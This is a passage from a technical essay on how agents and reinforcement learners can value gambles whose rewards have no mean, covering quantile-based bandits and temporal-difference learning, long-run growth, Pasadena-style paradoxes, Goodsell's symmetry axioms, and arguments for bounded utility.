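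AlexMennen replied that the inconsistency can also arise across scenarios, even if the agent makes just one decision in each. The agent might pay for one option in one scenario and for the other option in another, when swapping the two choices would have given the same overall chances of each outcome without any payment. To avoid this, the agent must fix its policy before it learns which scenario it is in. Armstrong's defence therefore works only for an agent that can plan for everything in advance and stick to the plan.

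### The mean of quantiles

Armstrong proposed a compromise in *Mean of quantiles* (2015). The agent averages the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile or, more generally, the n − 1 points that divide the distribution into n equally likely parts. With quartiles, the agent now takes the 49% chance of death into account, because the lower quartile is death, but it would still ignore a 20% chance. In general, the rule can overlook any disaster with a probability below 1/n.

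As n grows, the average of the n quantiles approaches the mean if there is one. The commenter gjm showed this by noting that the average approximates an integral equal to the mean. For a symmetric Cauchy reward, the average equals the centre for every n, because the quantiles on either side cancel in pairs. For the lopsided arm described earlier, whose gains are three times the size of its losses, it grows without limit, roughly as (2/π) log n. With a large n, the original problem also returns, because the agent will pay Pascal's mugger.

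Another commenter, Lumifer, asked what a compromise of this kind is supposed to optimise, and nobody in the discussion offered a criterion for choosing n other than what people find they want. Averaging quantiles also doesn't restore independence. With quartiles, the 60% chance of 2 scores 4/3 and beats the sure 1. But if each option is mixed with a 60% chance of 0, the ranking reverses, because the gamble then scores 0 and the other option scores 1/3.

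### Bandits that rank arms by other measures

Cowan and Katehakis (2018), in *Sequential Experimentation Under Generalized Ranking*, study bandits in which the designer ranks arms by any chosen function of their reward distributions, such as the median. They are interested in arms with infinite means, which cannot be ranked by their means. It is unclear how much reward an agent loses by playing an arm with a lower median, so they count how often the agent plays inferior arms instead of measuring lost reward.

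Their lower bound depends on how easily an agent could mistake an inferior arm for the best one. They measure this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which determines how fast data from one distribution rule out another. Let M be the smallest divergence from the inferior arm's distribution to any distribution in the assumed family that would rank above the best arm. Any policy that learns reliably on every problem in the family must then play the inferior arm at least about

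(log T) / M

times in T rounds, for large T. For two Cauchy arms with centres 1 and 0 and known scale 1, M is log(5/4), which gives about 62 plays of the worse arm in a million rounds. Heavy tails therefore do not make these arms intrinsically hard to tell apart.

Their policy gives each arm the highest rank that any distribution reasonably consistent with its data could have, then plays the top-ranked arm. They prove that it matches the lower bound for several families, including Pareto rewards with any tail index. The choice of measure still matters. Suppose two arms have Pareto rewards, C with a minimum of 1 and tail index 0.5, and D with a minimum of 10 and tail index 1. Both means are infinite. D has the higher median, 20 against 4, but C has the heavier tail and is more likely than D to exceed any amount above 100. An agent that ranks by the median settles on D and plays C about 60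 times in a million rounds. One that ranks by the tail index settles on C and plays D about 70 times. The mathematics works equally well for both measures, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

That policy relies on knowing the family of distributions. A *quantile bandit* can do without this knowledge, because the share of an arm's rewards that fall below its true median is an average of zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality applies to it however heavy the tails are. In place of the usual average plus bonus, the agent uses the sample quantile at level

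1/2 + √(log T / n),

where n is the number of times it has played the arm. This estimate falls below the true median with probability at most 1/T². Suppose a share 1/2 + Δ of an inferior arm's rewards fall below the best arm's median. The agent then stops choosing that arm after about 4 (log T)/Δ² plays. For the two Cauchy arms Δ is 1/4, since three quarters of the worse arm's rewards are below 1, so the agent plays it about 900 times in a million rounds.

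The guarantee doesn't require the reward distribution to have finite moments or be symmetric, but it applies to the median of a single reward, not of the total. A quantile bandit choosing between the sure 1 and the jackpot arm therefore settles on the sure 1. Armstrong's agent would not make this mistake, because it chooses between whole policies.

### Quantile temporal-difference learning

Quantile temporal-difference learning, or QTD, extends this idea to problems with many states. It stores m estimates θ₁, …, θₘ for each state, which approximate the quantiles of the return at levels τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m). With m = 5, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. After each reward, the algorithm forms m targets by adding the reward to γ times each of the next state's estimates. It then updates

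θᵢ ← θᵢ + α (τᵢ − share of targets below θᵢ),

where α is the step size. An estimate stops drifting when, on average, a share τᵢ of the targets fall below it, which is what makes it a quantile.

Each update depends only on the order of the targets and estimates, so no reward can move an estimate by more than α. With α = 0.01, a reward of 50,000 puts every target above every estimate, which raises the median estimate by 0.005 and the top one by 0.009. A reward of 50 billion would raise them by the same amounts. Ordinary temporal-difference learning would raise its estimate by 500 after the reward of 50,000. With standard Cauchy rewards and γ = 0, the median estimate fluctuates around the centre with a standard deviation of about 0.06 at α = 0.01 and 0.02 at α = 0.001. Smaller steps therefore improve its accuracy, but they don't improve the accuracy of ordinary temporal-difference learning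 on the same rewards.

Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) proved in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that the quantile estimates converge with probability 1, provided the step sizes have an infinite sum and shrink faster than 1/log k, where k is the number of updates. This allows steps such as 1/√k, which the usual conditions for ordinary temporal-difference learning exclude. If the reward distributions have gaps, several sets of quantiles may satisfy the equations, and the theorem guarantees only that the estimates approach the collection of these solutions.

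Rowland and colleagues allow rewards with infinite variance but assume a finite mean, so their theorem does not cover Cauchy rewards. One part of their argument needs no mean and therefore still applies. If the algorithm could replace each estimate with the exact quantile of its targets, every such step would bring any two tables of estimates closer together by a factor of γ. Repeating these exact steps would therefore converge to a single table, even with Cauchy rewards. For an arm with centre 1 and γ = 0.9, a single median estimate should settle at 10, the centre of the true return. The theorem leaves open whether the algorithm itself always converges to this table when rewards are Cauchy.

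Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, added rates of convergence. With suitably tuned step sizes that shrink like 1/t, the error after T updates is of order √(m/T), up to logarithmic factors. With a constant step size, the error falls to a level proportional to the square root of that step size. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 with smooth densities, so their result does not extend the theory to heavier tails. The evidence for heavier tails comes from simulation. In *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, the large improvement over ordinary temporal-difference learning came from a version with 128 quantiles, and the rewards had infinite variance but still had a mean.

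Bounding the step can make the estimates miss rare, large rewards. Suppose an agent always plays the jackpot arm, with γ = 0.9999. Its return is typically around 20,000. Yet with fewer than 500 quantiles, every estimate settles at 0, because each update uses only one reward and even the highest quantile level is below 0.999, the probability of getting nothing on a single play. An agent that averages its m estimates to get a single value for each action is in effect using Armstrong's mean of quantiles, which misses jackpots in the same way when m is too small.

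### Long-run growth

A related proposal replaces the mean with a single agent's long-run growth. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a coin toss. An agent stakes all its wealth in each round, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Its expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so its typical wealth shrinks by about 5% a round. The process is *non-ergodic*, meaning that the average over many agents differs from the average over time for one agent.

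A standard policy-gradient algorithm chose what fraction to stake. After 1,000 rounds, the median of 100 trained agents had 0.00025 left. When the algorithm was instead rewarded for increases in the logarithm of wealth, the median was 5,645. The original policy had the higher mean, the quantity it was trained to maximize, at about 48,000 over a million runs, against 15,883 over a hundred runs of the logarithmic policy. Almost all of the original policy's mean came from a few very lucky runs.

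The Kelly criterion, a betting rule from 1956, gives the constant stake that maximises long-run growth. In the coin toss, this is a quarter of the agent's wealth, which yields growth of 0.6% a round. *The Kelly system maximizes median fortune* (Ethier, 2004) links the rule to the median. Over an even number of tosses, the median agent gets equally many heads and tails, so the stake that maximises growth also maximises median wealth.

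The logarithm is an example of an *ergodicity transformation*, which rescales accumulated reward so that its changes have the same average over time as over agents. The idea comes from *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), which shows how to express growth as an expected value. Baumann and colleagues estimate the transformation from data, while *Beyond expected value* (2025) estimates the growth rate directly and lets the designer weight it against the ordinary mean. Maximising growth in the coin toss is equivalent to maximising expected utility when utility is the logarithm of wealth. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), a critique of the wider programme, also interprets the programme as a recommendation to maximise geometric growth. Non-ergodicity alone cannot justify that goal, because an agent that values each unit of wealth equally has reason to stake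 everything.

The proposal matters most when gains and losses are proportional to what the agent already has. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) adds cases in which the agent can enter a state it cannot leave. In one example, a delivery robot earns 90 points per trip on a direct route with a 1% risk of destruction, or 80 on a safe one. The direct route has the higher average for a single trip, but the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips. An agent that looks only one trip ahead can therefore correct its mistake by using a longer horizon, while still maximizing the mean.

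When rewards are independent and add up, the average over time equals the mean if there is one, so no transformation is needed. If the rewards are Cauchy, the average over time does not converge, and an agent has no long-run growth rate to maximise. The method for learning a transformation also assumes that the transformed changes have finite variance.

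## Extending expected utility to gambles without a mean

We can extend expected utility to gambles without a mean by keeping it wherever it exists and adding a rule for the remaining gambles. This is more conservative than ranking gambles by their medians, which abandons expected utility even for gambles that have a mean. Payoffs in this section are in units of utility, not money or raw reward, so they already account for any tendency of large amounts to matter less.

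The main reason to extend expected utility to gambles without a mean is that some values have no natural upper limit. An agent that cares equally about each life it saves, however many it has saved already, has unbounded utility. Bounding its utility would require it to treat another million lives as almost worthless beyond some point. With a stronger rule for combining utilities with probabilities, the agent could keep its original values.

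Any extension should agree with the ordinary mean when there is one. This rules out passing each payoff through a nonlinear increasing function, averaging the results and converting the average back. With the arctangent, this method always gives a number. But Gray and Vogt point out that the method matches the ordinary mean in every case only if the function is a straight line, and then it works only for gambles that have a mean.

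### The Pasadena and Altadena games

Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, posed the problem with a coin game they called the Pasadena game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the payoff is 2^n/n when n is odd and −2^n/n when n is even. The player therefore gets 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, −4 with probability 1/16, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

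1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order the series adds up to ln 2, about 0.69. But its positive terms alone add up to infinity and its negative terms to minus infinity, so the total depends on the order. Repeatedly adding one positive term and then four negative ones gives 0, while adding four positive terms for every negative one gives about 1.39. For any other number, some order gives that total, and other orders give infinity or minus infinity.

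Nover and Hájek reject the reply that the order of the tosses is the natural order for summing the payoffs. An agent could play the same gamble on a wheel with one sector for each payoff, sized by its probability, and a wheel has no first sector. They also reject proposals to restrict decision theory to finitely many states or to bounded utility.

The Altadena game uses the same coin as the Pasadena game and pays 1 more in every case. It is clearly better, but expected utility does not rank the two games because neither has an expected utility. An agent might reasonably decline to assign a value to the Pasadena game, but being undecided between the two games is much harder to defend.

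The usual axioms do not determine a value for the Pasadena game either. Terrence Fine proved that a standard set of them is consistent with any finite value. Hájek and Nover had already suggested in *Perplexing expectations* (2006) that further axioms might fix the value, and in *Complex Expectations* (2008) they took Fine's result as a reason to look for some.

Alexander (2012), in *Decision theory meets the Witch of Agnesi*, brought the Cauchy distribution into this debate. A gamble with Cauchy payoffs is harder to value than the Pasadena game because its outcomes form a continuum, so there is no order of tosses to sum them in, and because its tails are slightly heavier, which matters for the first proposed extension.

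### Weak expectations

Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, suggested that the long-run payout of repeated plays might constrain the value of a single play. A gamble's *weak expectation* is the number, if one exists, to which the average payout of repeated independent plays converges in probability, as in the weak law of large numbers. If a gamble has a finite mean, its weak expectation equals that mean.

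The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2, and the Altadena game has one of ln 2 + 1, so the rule ranks them correctly. But the averages converge very slowly. In a million plays of the Pasadena game, there is about a 6% chance of at least one payoff larger than a million in absolute value, which would shift the average by more than 1. In a billion plays, the chance of a payoff larger than a billion is still about 3%. For the Cauchy gamble, this chance does not shrink as the number of plays grows, so the gamble has no weak expectation.

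Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, used a modified Pasadena game to argue that a long-run average may be a very poor measure of a single play. On this view, an agent should not value a single play at its weak expectation without further information. Sprenger and Heesen also doubt that an agent must value a single play this way, and prefer to bound utility.

Ordinary means can have the same defect. The arm that pays 2,000 once in 1,000 plays has a mean of 2, yet a single play almost always pays nothing. But the axioms of expected utility support using the mean even for a single play of that arm, whereas Easwaran's argument from repeated play does not support using weak expectations for a single play.

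It would be better to reach the same value without mentioning repeated play. Goodsell (2025) does this for the Pasadena game in *Symmetries of Value*, deriving ln 2 from axioms about single gambles. Goodsell reports that Hájek had counted five proposals besides weak expectation that give the game this value. That agreement makes ln 2 more credible for the Pasadena game, but it doesn't help with gambles that have no weak expectation.

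### Principal values

Easwaran proposed a broader rule in 2014, which Meacham sets out in *Difference Minimizing Theory* (2019). The agent ignores all payoffs larger than n in size, calculates the expectation of the rest, and lets n grow. The limit, if there is one, is the gamble's *principal value*. For a standard Cauchy gamble, gains and losses cancel at every n, so the principal value is 0. Gray and Vogt show that the limit is still 0 if the cut-offs are centred on any other point, as with 5 − n and 5 + n.

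Some gambles have a principal value but lose it when a constant is added to every payoff. Gray and Vogt give the example of a game that pays 2^n or −2^n, each with probability 1/2^(n+1), for every positive whole number n. Its principal value is 0, so adding 1 to every payoff ought to raise its value to 1. But as the cut-offs widen, each loss of 2^n − 1 enters the truncated expectation shortly before the matching gain of 2^n + 1, so the expectation keeps falling to about 1/2 and returning to about 1. Easwaran avoids such cases by requiring the principal value to be stable under shifts, but this rule gives the original game no value, even though its payoffs are symmetric about 0.

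A principal value can exist when a weak expectation does not, as in Bartha's *Arroyo game*. For each positive integer n, the player has probability 1/(n(n + 1)) of gaining n + 1 if n is odd, or losing n + 1 if n is even. The first three payoffs are 2 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/6, and 4 with probability 1/12. The series for the game's expectation has the same terms as that of the Pasadena game, and the principal value is again ln 2.

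The Arroyo game's tails are as heavy as those of the Cauchy distribution. Even after many plays, the average payoff is more than 1.57 away from ln 2 about half the time. An agent that values the game at ln 2 therefore cannot defend that value as a forecast of the average payoff over repeated plays. The median payoff is 2, so ln 2 is not the typical result of a single play either.

### Comparing gambles without valuing them

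Choosing the Altadena game over the Pasadena game requires only a comparison. Colyvan's *relative expectation*, proposed in 2008, makes the comparison directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the rule for two gambles f and g as

sum over all states of P(state) × (utility of f − utility of g).

The agent prefers f if this sum is positive. For the Altadena and Pasadena games, every difference is 1, so the sum is 1. The rule also ranks a Cauchy gamble below a copy of it that pays 1 more on every draw.

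Meacham describes three gaps in relative expectation. First, it requires the probabilities of the states to be the same whichever gamble the agent chooses. Suppose an agent can either win or lose 1 on a fair coin, or win or lose 2 on a coin that a friend will bias in the agent's favour if the agent makes the larger bet. Ordinary expected utility recommends the larger bet, but relative expectation does not apply.

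The second gap matters more for bandits. If the Altadena and Pasadena games use different coins, the difference between their payoffs has no mean, so the rule cannot rank them. The same is true of two arms with independent Cauchy rewards, because the difference between their rewards is also Cauchy. The rule does not even imply that two independent plays of the same Cauchy gamble are equally good.

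Meacham closes both gaps by matching payoffs by rank instead of by state. The agent compares the median of one gamble with the median of the other, the 90th percentile with the 90th percentile, and so on, then averages the differences. This makes the differences as small as possible. If v_f(p) is the payoff of f at quantile p, the comparison becomes

∫₀¹ (v_f(p) − v_g(p)) dp.

The quantiles of two independent Cauchy gambles with centres 1 and 0 and the same scale always differ by 1. But if one scale is 2 and the other is 1, the differences between quantiles grow without limit in both tails and have no mean.

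The third gap is that relative expectation cannot compare a Cauchy or Pasadena gamble with a sure amount, because that comparison requires the gamble's expectation, which doesn't exist. Rank matching doesn't fill this gap, but Meacham fills it by adding principal values. Colyvan and Hájek (2016), in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, concede that relative expectation solves only some of the problems. They say the same of Bartha's rival theory, which compares two gambles by measuring each against a third that is worse than both.

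### Symmetry as an axiom

Goodsell starts from axioms instead of a formula. Under the standard axioms, which make up most of the list, the agent can rank any two gambles, its ranking is transitive and satisfies independence, and it ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. Goodsell adds *stochastic dominance*, which makes one gamble better than another if its chance of exceeding each threshold is at least as high, and is higher for at least one threshold.

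Dominance ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game even if they use different coins. It also ranks a Cauchy gamble with centre 1 above one with centre 0 and the same scale. It ranks the St Petersburg game above any sure amount, so Goodsell has to drop the usual assumption that every gamble is exactly as good as some sure outcome. But dominance alone does not rank a standard Cauchy gamble against a sure 0, because the gamble has a higher chance of beating 1 and a lower chance of beating −1 than the sure 0 does.

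Two further axioms, the *affine symmetry principles*, settle such cases. Under the positive principle, multiplying every payoff in two gambles by the same positive number and adding the same constant does not change their ranking. Under the negative principle, multiplying by a negative number instead reverses the ranking.

These principles resemble the familiar fact that a utility scale has no fixed zero or unit, but they go further. Changing the scale gives the same outcomes new numbers, while the symmetry principles compare gambles over different outcomes. For example, if an agent prefers some gamble to a sure 0, it must also prefer the gamble with doubled payoffs to a sure 0. This follows when expected utilities exist, but Goodsell proves that the other axioms do not imply it for every gamble.

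A standard Cauchy gamble is worth exactly 0, because reversing the sign of every payoff leaves its distribution unchanged. If the gamble were better than a sure 0, the reversed gamble would have to be worse than a sure 0, which is impossible because they are the same gamble. By the same argument, it cannot be worse. Shifting and stretching the gamble shows that a Cauchy gamble with centre c is worth c, whatever its scale. Zhong and colleagues' bandit algorithms also rank Cauchy arms by their centres, but they do so because they treat extreme rewards as noise, whereas here the extreme payoffs count in full.

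The *alternating St Petersburg game* shows how much the principles can add. It pays (−2)^n if the first heads comes on toss n, so the player gets −2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The terms of the expectation are −1, 1, −1, 1, and so on, so their running total alternates between −1 and 0. The game has no weak expectation or principal value.

Goodsell's argument relies on the game containing a scaled copy of itself. With probability 1/2 the first toss is heads and the player gets −2. Otherwise the rest of the game is the original game with every payoff multiplied by −2. If the game were better than a sure −1/2, the multiplied version would be worse than a sure 1, by the negative principle. The original game would then be worse than an even chance of −2 and 1, which has an expected utility of −1/2, contradicting the assumption. Assuming that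 the game is worse than −1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so the game is worth exactly −1/2.

The argument can be written as the equation V = ½(−2) + ½(−2V), whose only solution is −1/2. The ordinary St Petersburg game also contains a copy of itself, but with every payoff doubled, so its equation is V = 1 + V, which has no finite solution.

For the Pasadena game, Goodsell needs one more axiom, a form of continuity. It applies when a sequence of gambles approaches a limit gamble, meaning that the expected size of the difference in payoffs tends to zero. If every gamble in the sequence is at least as good as a given alternative, the limit must be too. Together with the symmetry principles, this axiom implies relative expectation theory.

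Goodsell then makes every loss in the Pasadena game larger, changing −4/2 to −4/1, −16/4 to −16/3, and so on. This reduces the payoff by ln 2 on average. In the modified game, each loss is twice the preceding gain and half as likely. Goodsell shows that this game is as good as a symmetric gamble and therefore worth 0, so the original game must be worth ln 2.

### Folded expectations

The same axioms justify a general formula, which Goodsell calls the *folded expectation*. The agent cancels gains against equally likely losses of the same size, then takes the ordinary expectation of whatever remains:

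∫₀^∞ [P(X > z) − P(X < −z)] dz.

The positive and negative parts of this integral must both be finite. For a standard Cauchy gamble, the two probabilities are equal at every z, so the result is 0. A Cauchy gamble with centre c gives c. The formula also works for the symmetric game that pays 2^n or −2^n, where the result is 0. Adding 1 to every payoff in that game raises the result to 1.

In the Arroyo game, adding 0.5 to every payoff changes the first gain and loss to 2.5 and −2.5, with probabilities 1/2 and 1/6. After they cancel, a gain of 2.5 remains with probability 1/3. The next pair leaves a gain of 4.5 with probability 1/30, and the one after that a gain of 6.5 with probability 1/105. The remaining gains have an ordinary expectation of ln 2 + 0.5, so the original game is worth ln 2. In the Pasadena game, cancelling leaves another series whose total depends on the order of its terms,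 so the formula gives no value.

The table compares the rules. The last row uses all of Goodsell's axioms, including continuity.

| Rule | Cauchy, centre 0 | Pasadena | Arroyo | Alternating St Petersburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak expectation | None | ln 2 | None | None |
| Principal value | 0 | ln 2 | ln 2 | None |
| Relative expectation, compared with a sure amount | None | None | None | None |
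| Folded expectation | 0 | None | ln 2 | None |
| Affine symmetry | 0 | ln 2 | ln 2 | −1/2 |

Whenever two of these rules assign a value to the same game, they assign the same value. Goodsell conjectures that the axioms imply Easwaran's weak expectations or principal values in general, but has not proved it.

### Are the axioms consistent?

Goodsell proves that these strong axioms are consistent with one another. The proof starts from a partial ranking based on equal cut-offs. One gamble is at least as good as another if, for any positive margin, however small, its truncated expectation falls short by no more than that margin at all large enough cut-offs. This ranking satisfies every axiom except completeness, which fails because some truncated expectations keep oscillating as the cut-off grows.

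Goodsell then extends the ranking to the pairs it leaves unranked. One can choose a ranking for any such pair and apply the same decision to every stretched or reversed version of the comparison. This never causes a conflict, essentially because stretching and reversing give the same result in either order. Zorn's lemma, a standard tool of set theory, then guarantees that some complete ranking satisfies all the axioms.

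The lemma does not identify that ranking or show that it is the only one. Lauwers proved in 2016 that constructive mathematics, which accepts only objects that one can explicitly build, does not accept a complete ranking that satisfies the other axioms. So the axioms determine how an agent should judge particular gambles, but they do not provide a procedure for comparing every pair of gambles it might face.

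### Why cut both tails equally?

Wilkinson credits Alexander and Easwaran with the objection that equal cut-offs are arbitrary. With cut-offs at −c and 2c, the value of a standard Cauchy gamble approaches (ln 2)/π, about 0.22, as c grows, whereas cut-offs at −c and c give 0.

An agent that adopted these unequal cut-offs would value any Cauchy gamble at its centre plus 0.22 times its scale, so it would prefer a Cauchy gamble with centre 0 and scale 10 to a sure 2. Another agent, with cut-offs at −2c and c, would need a bonus of more than 2.2 before accepting the same gamble. Both would still follow expected utility for every gamble with a finite mean, so in effect each would have an attitude to risk that appears only when the mean doesn't exist.

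Among Goodsell's symmetry principles, only the negative one excludes unequal cut-offs, because they are consistent with shifting and stretching Cauchy gambles. Wilkinson's extension removes equal probabilities from the two ends of the distribution. Wilkinson defends this similarly, arguing that a symmetric gamble should be worth its centre and that only a symmetric method of cutting always gives that result.

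This defence is convincing if the payoffs are utilities, which already include the agent's attitude to risk. Ordinary expected utility treats a gain and an equally likely loss of the same size as cancelling, and the extension does the same for gambles without a mean. The defence is weaker for raw rewards, because a designer may care more about avoiding a reward of −1,000 than about getting one of 1,000.

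Equal cut-offs also make the value extremely sensitive to small asymmetries. If every gain in a standard Cauchy gamble is increased by 1%, the truncated expectation grows without limit as the cut-offs increase, so the gamble is better than any sure amount; if every loss is increased by 1% instead, it is worse than any sure amount. Dominance and affine symmetry imply the same rankings, so choosing a different formula would not help an agent that accepts these axioms. With gains 1% larger, the truncated expectation reaches 1 only when the cut-offs exceed 10^136. An agent estimating the two tails from data could never measure them accurately enough to rule out such a difference.

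### What the extensions give up

When gambles have means, the mean of their total payoff is the sum of their means, however the gambles depend on one another. Values assigned to gambles without a mean cannot always be added this way. Puccetti and colleagues showed that 25 standard Cauchy gambles can depend on one another so that their payoffs always add up to −25. Suppose an agent values each gamble at 0 and receives a bonus of 0.5 for accepting it. If the agent judges each offer separately, it accepts all 25 and is certain to lose 12.5 overall. To avoid this, it has to judge the offers together.

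The example challenges *stochastic equivalence*, the principle that gambles with the same probabilities of the same utilities are equally good. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that this principle and some other plausible assumptions are jointly inconsistent when utility is unbounded. One response is to let a gamble's value depend on which states produce its payoffs. Meacham rejects that response and keeps both stochastic equivalence and stochastic dominance, arguing that differences such as whether a gamble uses coins or dice cannot matter to a rational agent. But Wilkinson points out that Meacham's theory violates independence. Goodsell keeps independence as an axiom and gives no general formula.

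Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014) worked on another extension in *Decision Theory without Finite Standard Expected Value* and published it in 2016. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it combines infinite weak expectations with relative expectations that may be intervals instead of single numbers. Unlike Meacham's theory, it does not preserve stochastic dominance and stochastic equivalence.

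An interval is a suitable value for a gamble whose truncated expectation oscillates without converging. The alternating St Petersburg game, for example, could have a value of "between −1 and 0". An agent would then prefer a sure 1 to the game and the game to a sure −2, without having to rank the game against −1/2. Goodsell's proof rules this out only if the agent's ranking is complete. Without completeness, the proof's two contradictions show only that the game is neither better nor worse than −1/2, so the game and −1/2 may be incomparable. The argument that a standard Cauchy gamble is worth 0 also requires completeness.

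## Bounding utility and refusing to treat the score as utility

Rules such as the folded expectation assume that every payoff is an amount of utility and that utility can grow without limit. A designer can reject both assumptions. The number an agent receives is only a score until someone shows that it measures value. If utility levels off at very high and very low scores, every gamble has an expected utility, including a Cauchy gamble, but someone has to decide where utility levels off.

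### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem delivers

The theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 derives a utility function from an agent's preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four axioms: the agent can compare any two gambles, its ranking is transitive, and it satisfies independence, which choosing by the median violates, and continuity. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good as B. An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks gambles by the expectation of some utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of its zero and its unit.

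Continuity also lets us measure utility. We can assign utility 0 to a score of 0 and utility 1 to a score of 100, then find the gamble between those two scores that the agent considers as good as a sure 50. If that gamble has a 70% chance of 100, a score of 50 has utility 0.7. Maximising the mean score would treat a sure 50 as equal to a 50% chance of 100, which gets this agent's preferences wrong even though every mean in the example exists. The theorem therefore supports taking the expectation of a score only if the agent ranks gambles by their expected score.

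### Why continuity over all gambles requires a bound

The axioms allow unbounded utility when they apply only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but they conflict with it when they must also cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

Suppose utility has no upper limit. Then some outcome is worth at least 2, another at least 4, another at least 8, and so on. We can build a St Petersburg gamble G that gives the nth of these outcomes with probability 1/2^n. If we stop G after n terms and give an outcome worth 0 otherwise, the shortened gamble has an expected utility of at least n. G dominates every shortened version, so it is better than any single outcome.

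Let A be an outcome worth 0 and B an outcome worth 1. By continuity, there must be some probability p for which a gamble that gives G with probability p, and A otherwise, is exactly as good as B. p can't be 0, because A is worse than B. It can't be one in a million either, because even if G were cut off after two million terms, it would contribute at least 2, which is more than B is worth. The same reasoning rules out every other positive p, so utility must have an upper limit. A similar argument, using a gamble with ever larger losses, shows that utility must also have a lower limit.

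Making utility grow more slowly than reward does not always make its expectation finite. In Cramer's answer to the St Petersburg game, value grows like the square root of money. This would give a Cauchy reward a finite expected utility, since the square root of its absolute value has a mean of √2, about 1.41. But prizes of 4^n with probability 1/2^n would make the expectation infinite again, and Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that suitable prizes exist for any unbounded utility. A square root is enough if the designer is certain that the tails are no heavier than the Cauchy's, but guaranteeing a finite expectation for every possible gamble requires a bounded utility.

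The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone offered a St Petersburg game in units of utility may also take the offer as a reason to reject the continuity axiom. That person must then define a unit of utility another way, because the usual definition relies on continuity.

### Savage's route

In 1954, Leonard Savage gave axioms for deriving an agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences between acts that assign an outcome to every state of the world. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) recounts that Peter Fishburn and Savage later discovered that the axioms imply bounded utility, which Savage had not foreseen.

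Two of the axioms are enough to show the conflict. P7 implies that if one act is at least as good as every outcome of another, it is at least as good as the other act. The *sure-thing principle* makes the preference between two acts depend only on the states in which they differ. One St Petersburg act might pay 2, 4, 8 and so on, and another 3, 4, 8 and so on. Both are better than any single outcome, so by P7 each is at least as good as the other. But they differ only in the first prize, so the sure-thing principle makes the act that starts with 3 strictly better.

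Wakker blames a different axiom, the requirement that the agent can compare all acts. His own theorem relaxes only this requirement and allows unbounded utility for acts with a finite expectation, such as those with normally distributed utilities. In place of full comparability, it assumes, roughly, that capping an act's payoffs at a high enough level does not reverse a strict preference. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, had already given axioms of this kind for gambles with known probabilities, and an online essay, *Utility need not be bounded*, revises Savage's axioms to the same end. So an agent can have unbounded utility and orthodox preferences as long as every gamble it considers has a mean. None of these theorems covers an agent with Cauchy payoffs in units of utility.

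### Impossibility results

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows how such an agent can go wrong. In its example, Lin values every extra dollar equally and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket for another St Petersburg game, played with a different coin, in exchange for hers. Travelling to make the exchange costs $50, less than the $100 she would gain, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the second game has paid $16. Her own ticket is still unresolved and worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the second game had paid, so she would have been better off staying at home.

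If Lin foresaw her change of mind, she would save the fare, but in a slight variation of the story this foresight would lead her to pay $50 to avoid learning a result. She violates what Russell and Isaacs call the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. It says that if one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to a question, it is at least as good overall, whether the number of answers is finite or countably infinite. Savage's principle covers only the finite case. Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for accepting Savage's principle, such as not choosing a strategy that is certain to do worse than another, apply just as well to the infinite case.

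Cauchy payoffs cause the same trouble. Once an agent learns that a Cauchy payoff is positive, the payoff has an infinite mean, so two such payoffs could replace Lin's tickets.

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without assuming a utility function or even a transitive ranking. The argument starts with a gamble whose prizes are worth 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Each prize is then replaced with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. Every replacement is an improvement; for example, a sure 1 becomes an even chance of 3 or nothing. Yet each prize ends up with the same probability as before, so if improving every part of a gamble improves the whole, this gamble is better than itself.

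When utility is unbounded in both directions, a weaker principle leads to a contradiction: a mixture of gambles that are all better than some outcome must be better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Christiano's proof uses prizes that alternate between gains and losses. A standard Cauchy gamble works too. Sort its payoffs into groups:

- losses up to 10 and gains up to 100;
- losses from 10 to 100 and gains from 100 to 10,000;
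- losses from 100 to 1,000 and gains from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and so on.

The mean is about 0.76 in the first group and about 23 in the second, and it keeps rising in later groups. An agent that learned only which group its payoff belonged to would always prefer the gamble to a sure 0.5. If gains and losses swap places in the list, every group has a mean below −0.75, and the agent would always prefer a sure −0.5. The principle then implies that the gamble is both better than a sure 0.5 and worse than a sure −0.5. Other groupings give every group a mean of exactly 1, or of any other number.

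Under Goodsell's axioms, this gamble can have a value of 0 without contradiction because the independence axiom covers only finite mixtures. An agent that follows these axioms must still accept that someone could ask it an innocent question to which any answer would change its mind.

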